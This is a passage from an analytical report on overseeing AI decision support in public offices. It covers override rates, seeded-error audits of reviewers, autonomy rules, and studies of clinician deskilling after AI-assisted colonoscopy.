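Recorded reasons may also matter in court. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Sokol recommended that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, and that they give a better reason than the fact that the system produced it.

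The office should also record how much help the system gave and how hard each case was. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that difficult cases tend to get more support. If officers do badly after a lot of help, the cause may be the difficulty of the cases rather than the help.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose two offices each process 1,000 applications and override ten recommendations:

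| | Accurate system, careful officers | Weaker system, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 990 | 900 |
| Errors corrected | 9 of 10 | 8 of 100 |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Right decisions after review | 998 | 906 |

A director who saw only the override rates could not tell the offices apart.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help people could apply for, but clerks had the final say. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. The report says they seldom intervened mainly because they lacked time to consider each case, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

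Those explanations suggest that the clerks were deferring to the computer, but the rate alone doesn't show that. Nor does it show how many people got the wrong profile, because nobody had established which profiles were correct. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. A clerk might therefore have left a result alone despite disagreeing with it.

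Like Virginia's pretrial officers, clerks could also change the result without a formal override by how they filled in the form. For instance, they had to choose which of 22 set answers matched a person's account of their main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how much discretion such judgments involved.

Other evidence was more informative about the system's quality. Poland's state audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and 44 per cent of job centres called it useless in their daily work. The government decided to scrap the system after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used.

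A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. The American bail judges overrode 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, and those who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

Override rates are more useful for deciding where to investigate. If an office's rate drops from 6 to 2 per cent in the week its caseload doubles, a manager should find out why. But in medicine, Sánchez classes monitoring override rates as a proposal that still needs testing.

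### An audit with planted errors

The office can measure the correction rate directly with seeded errors. Suppose it copies 550 closed files, changes the names and mixes them into its officers' normal work. The AI's recommendation is wrong in 50 of the copies, and a panel has confirmed that it is right in the other 500. At ten minutes each, reviewing the copies takes about 92 hours.

The officers catch 20 of the 50 errors, so c is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 28 to 54. They wrongly change 15 of the 500 right answers, so w is 3 per cent, with an interval from about 1.8 to 4.9.

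If the AI is right on 95 per cent of real applications, review with this correction rate breaks even when w is 2.1 per cent. The officers' w is higher, so their review appears to do harm. In every 1,000 applications, they would correct 20 of the AI's 50 errors but make 28 or 29 of its 950 right answers wrong, a net loss of eight or nine right answers.

But the interval for w includes 2.1 per cent, and the break-even point is also uncertain because it depends on c. Given both uncertainties, the effect of review could range from about 24 fewer right decisions per 1,000 to seven more. On this evidence, the office should neither abolish review nor claim that it works.

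Two checks could change the result. The first is of the AI's accuracy, which the calculation assumes is 95 per cent. At 93 per cent, the same officers would break even. The panel should also re-examine the 15 recommendations the officers changed. If five of them were errors that the panel had missed, w would fall to 2.0 per cent.

The office would need about 230 planted errors and 4,000 right answers to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a loss of this size. It can get the right answers from live work, where the panel needs to examine only the overrides, about 50 in every 1,000 cases. Meanwhile, a second officer could confirm each override before it takes effect. If she stopped half of the bad overrides and only a tenth of the good ones, review would gain about four correct decisions per 1,000 cases instead of losing eight or nine.

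The office should not use such an audit to rank its staff, because scores based on so few errors can differ widely by chance. If ten officers each receive five planted errors and each corrects 40 per cent of errors on average, each has about a one in 13 chance of correcting none and a one in 11 chance of correcting at least four.

Repeated audits can show whether officers are getting better at telling right output from wrong or only becoming more suspicious. Peh and colleagues analyse checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates the two. It measures discrimination as d′ = z(c) − z(w), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In this audit, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.88), or 1.63.

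Suppose the office then tells its officers to be more careful, and the next audit finds that c has risen to 50 per cent and w to 5 per cent. d′ is 1.64, almost unchanged. The officers object more readily but are no better at judging when they should, and review now causes a net loss of 22 or 23 correct decisions per 1,000.

### The ethics and limits of planting errors

The first duty is to keep planted errors from affecting real people. Using copies of closed files does this, because no applicant is waiting for a decision. If the office plants errors in live files instead, the software must stop any that the officer misses before a letter goes out. An adaptive system must also exclude audit files from its training data, or it will learn from the planted errors.

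Planting errors means deceiving staff about particular files. The office can make this fair by telling them in advance that audits happen, explaining what the results are for, and not disciplining anyone over a few misses. Officers who know about the audits may check more carefully, so a one-week audit may not show how they normally work. If audits continue all year, the extra care becomes part of normal work.

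Timing also matters because an officer who reviewed the 550 copies with no live files among them might become suspicious. The officer would find 9 per cent of the recommendations wrong, nearly twice the usual 5 per cent. Mixing the copies into 5,000 live files raises the share only to 5.4 per cent.

Choosing errors that resemble the ones the system makes is harder. An invented mistake may be easier to spot than a real one. The office could reuse the AI's past errors, but it only knows about those that somebody noticed, so the correction rate may still look too high. The panel's random sample is the best source, because the panel looks for errors whether or not anyone has complained. Some of the chosen errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning on a forged document.

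### When to give the system more or less autonomy

The office should decide what evidence would change the arrangement before it sees the results. Its rules might be:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| For one type of case, the AI's error rate is below the agreed limit even at the top of its interval, and review adds nothing | Let the AI decide that type alone, where the law allows, and audit a sample |
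| Review appears to do harm, but the interval includes no effect | Keep the review, add a second check on overrides and collect more data |
| The error rate exceeds the limit, or one error does serious harm | Have officers decide those cases until someone finds the cause |
| The model, form or eligibility rules change | Go back to fuller review and measure again |

For example, the office might let the system handle unchanged renewals if the top of the interval for its error rate is below 2 per cent. If the panel finds two errors in 400 cases, the estimated rate is 0.5 per cent and the top of the interval is about 1.8 per cent, so the system qualifies. It would not qualify with two errors in 100 cases, because the estimated rate alone would be 2 per cent.

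The system should lose autonomy faster than it gains it. A month of unnecessary review wastes staff time, but people can lose their homes if a system that decides alone has an unnoticed fault. Any officer on duty should be able to pause it. Giving it more autonomy should require agreement from both the manager responsible for the service and someone whose targets do not depend on speed. The supplier can provide evidence but should have no vote. The acceptable error rate is a policy choice, so whoever is responsible for housing policy should set it.

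Frequent checks will produce false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly signals a problem one time in 20, nearly half of all years will include at least one false alarm. After a mild alarm, the office can draw a larger sample before changing anything permanently. It should not wait for staff to report a decline, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment never mentioned that the AI was failing.

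A new model version makes the old measurements unreliable, even if the supplier calls the update minor. The office can remeasure the AI's accuracy overnight by running the new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers. It should keep those cases from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to them. Remeasuring the officers' c and w takes longer, because the audit needs fresh errors from the new version. Peh and colleagues would also remeasure what the AI can do alone when the wording or appearance of a task changes. The contract should require the supplier to announce every update so that the office knows when to retest.

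### The Polish colonoscopy study

If the correction rate falls while the system stays the same, officers may be losing skill. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills without practice. The best-known evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

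In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

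Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the unaided rate in the same months but no higher than the unaided rate before the software arrived.

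This pattern led Budzyń and colleagues to suggest that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial use the AI on some days and look less carefully on days without it, part of its apparent benefit will come from the comparison group getting worse.

The study has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients included more men and were slightly younger. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

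Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The detection rate was also below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to doctors in the United States.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with other measures not falling significantly. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, and the detection rate fell by a similar proportion. The fall in the average was measured less precisely, but it is in the same direction. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, but these are rare, and the data could not rule out a large change in either direction.

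### What later studies found

Two later studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

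| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly, and the apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared. The trial does not rule out some loss of skill, because its interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors also gained experience over the two years or so, which could have hidden a loss.

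Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. A patient examined on a day without AI is affected the same way whether her doctor has lost skill or got out of the habit of searching, but the difference matters a great deal to the manager because a habit may be quicker to restore.

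*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it put the software in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it in the rooms without AI, while the others did not change significantly. These doctors kept using AI in the other rooms, so it is harder to attribute the result to their having stopped using it. But over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons.

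Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of the same size. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, so the difference more likely reflects which patients were in each group. That is plausible, but it implies that matching had not made the groups fully comparable, which also weakens the reassuring result.

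Experiments outside medicine are mixed too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which people did worse at mathematics and reading immediately after brief help from AI, and another in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also cites a study that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. Their later performance depended more on how much they had still reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

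Most of these experiments concern learning a skill rather than losing one, so they are most relevant to officers who join after the AI is introduced. Even on learning, the evidence conflicts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

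### Unaided work, rotation and training

The evidence justifies measuring unaided skill, but not assuming that it will fall. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the system off.

The benefits office could have officers decide one application in 20 without the AI. If each of these takes 30 minutes instead of the usual ten, this adds about 17 hours per 1,000 applications, increasing total review time by a tenth. It could also reduce accuracy. If officers are right 85 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent with the AI, the 50 unaided decisions will include four or five extra mistakes. To avoid most of these, the office can compare each unaided decision with the AI's stored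 recommendation before sending it, and have a second officer settle the disagreements. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the officers', they will disagree on about nine of the 50 applications.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) turns such results into a drift rate, the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests. The method has been tried only in a simulation. In a real office, the main difficulty is small samples. If an officer's score on 50 files drops from 85 to 81 per cent over six months, the margin of error on that drop is about 15 points either way. With 20 officers doing 50 files each, the margin shrinks to about three points, so the office could detect a four-point fall across the team but not in one officer.

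The files must be equally difficult each time. Introducing the AI in some teams before others also helps, because a fall in every team, including those without AI, would point to a cause other than the AI.

Rotation gives officers longer spells of unaided work, for example a month deciding hardship claims. It keeps them in contact with applicants and whole files, but every move requires a handover, and new arrivals may be slow. Practice on old files puts no applicant at risk and lets officers learn the right answer immediately. If 20 officers each practise for two hours a month, that takes 40 hours of staff time a month. However, officers who know they are practising may search harder than they do in their normal work, so practice results are a poor substitute for results from live cases.

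Changing how people use the AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback meant to help them decide when to rely on an assistant later performed about as well without it as people who had never had one, but no better.

### Skills that nobody needs

This effort is wasted if the skill no longer matters. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people can reasonably practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They compare this with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths might take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view.

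Peh and colleagues cite research from before the 1990s in which calculators generally did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. Those pupils were still getting traditional lessons, so the comparison with calculators supports only a limited conclusion. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that pilots, too, must regularly fly without autopilot, and it recommends that employers require people who oversee AI to practise regularly without it.

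That article's test is whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This test is too strict when checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, an officer can compare an income figure with a payslip even if she has forgotten how to calculate the whole award.

Staff can let a skill lapse if nobody will need it to catch the system's errors, hear appeals, keep the service going during a breakdown or establish the right answers for an audit. They can probably stop practising how to convert weekly wages into monthly ones by hand, but they still need to know how to read a self-employed applicant's accounts, because someone has to recognise when the system has misjudged them.

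Not everyone has to keep that skill. The office could have four of its 20 officers decide self-employed claims unaided every week, at about a fifth of the cost of having all 20 do so. It would then have to send any accounts that need review to those four, because once the other 16 had lost the skill, they could sign off on an account but could no longer tell whether the system was right.
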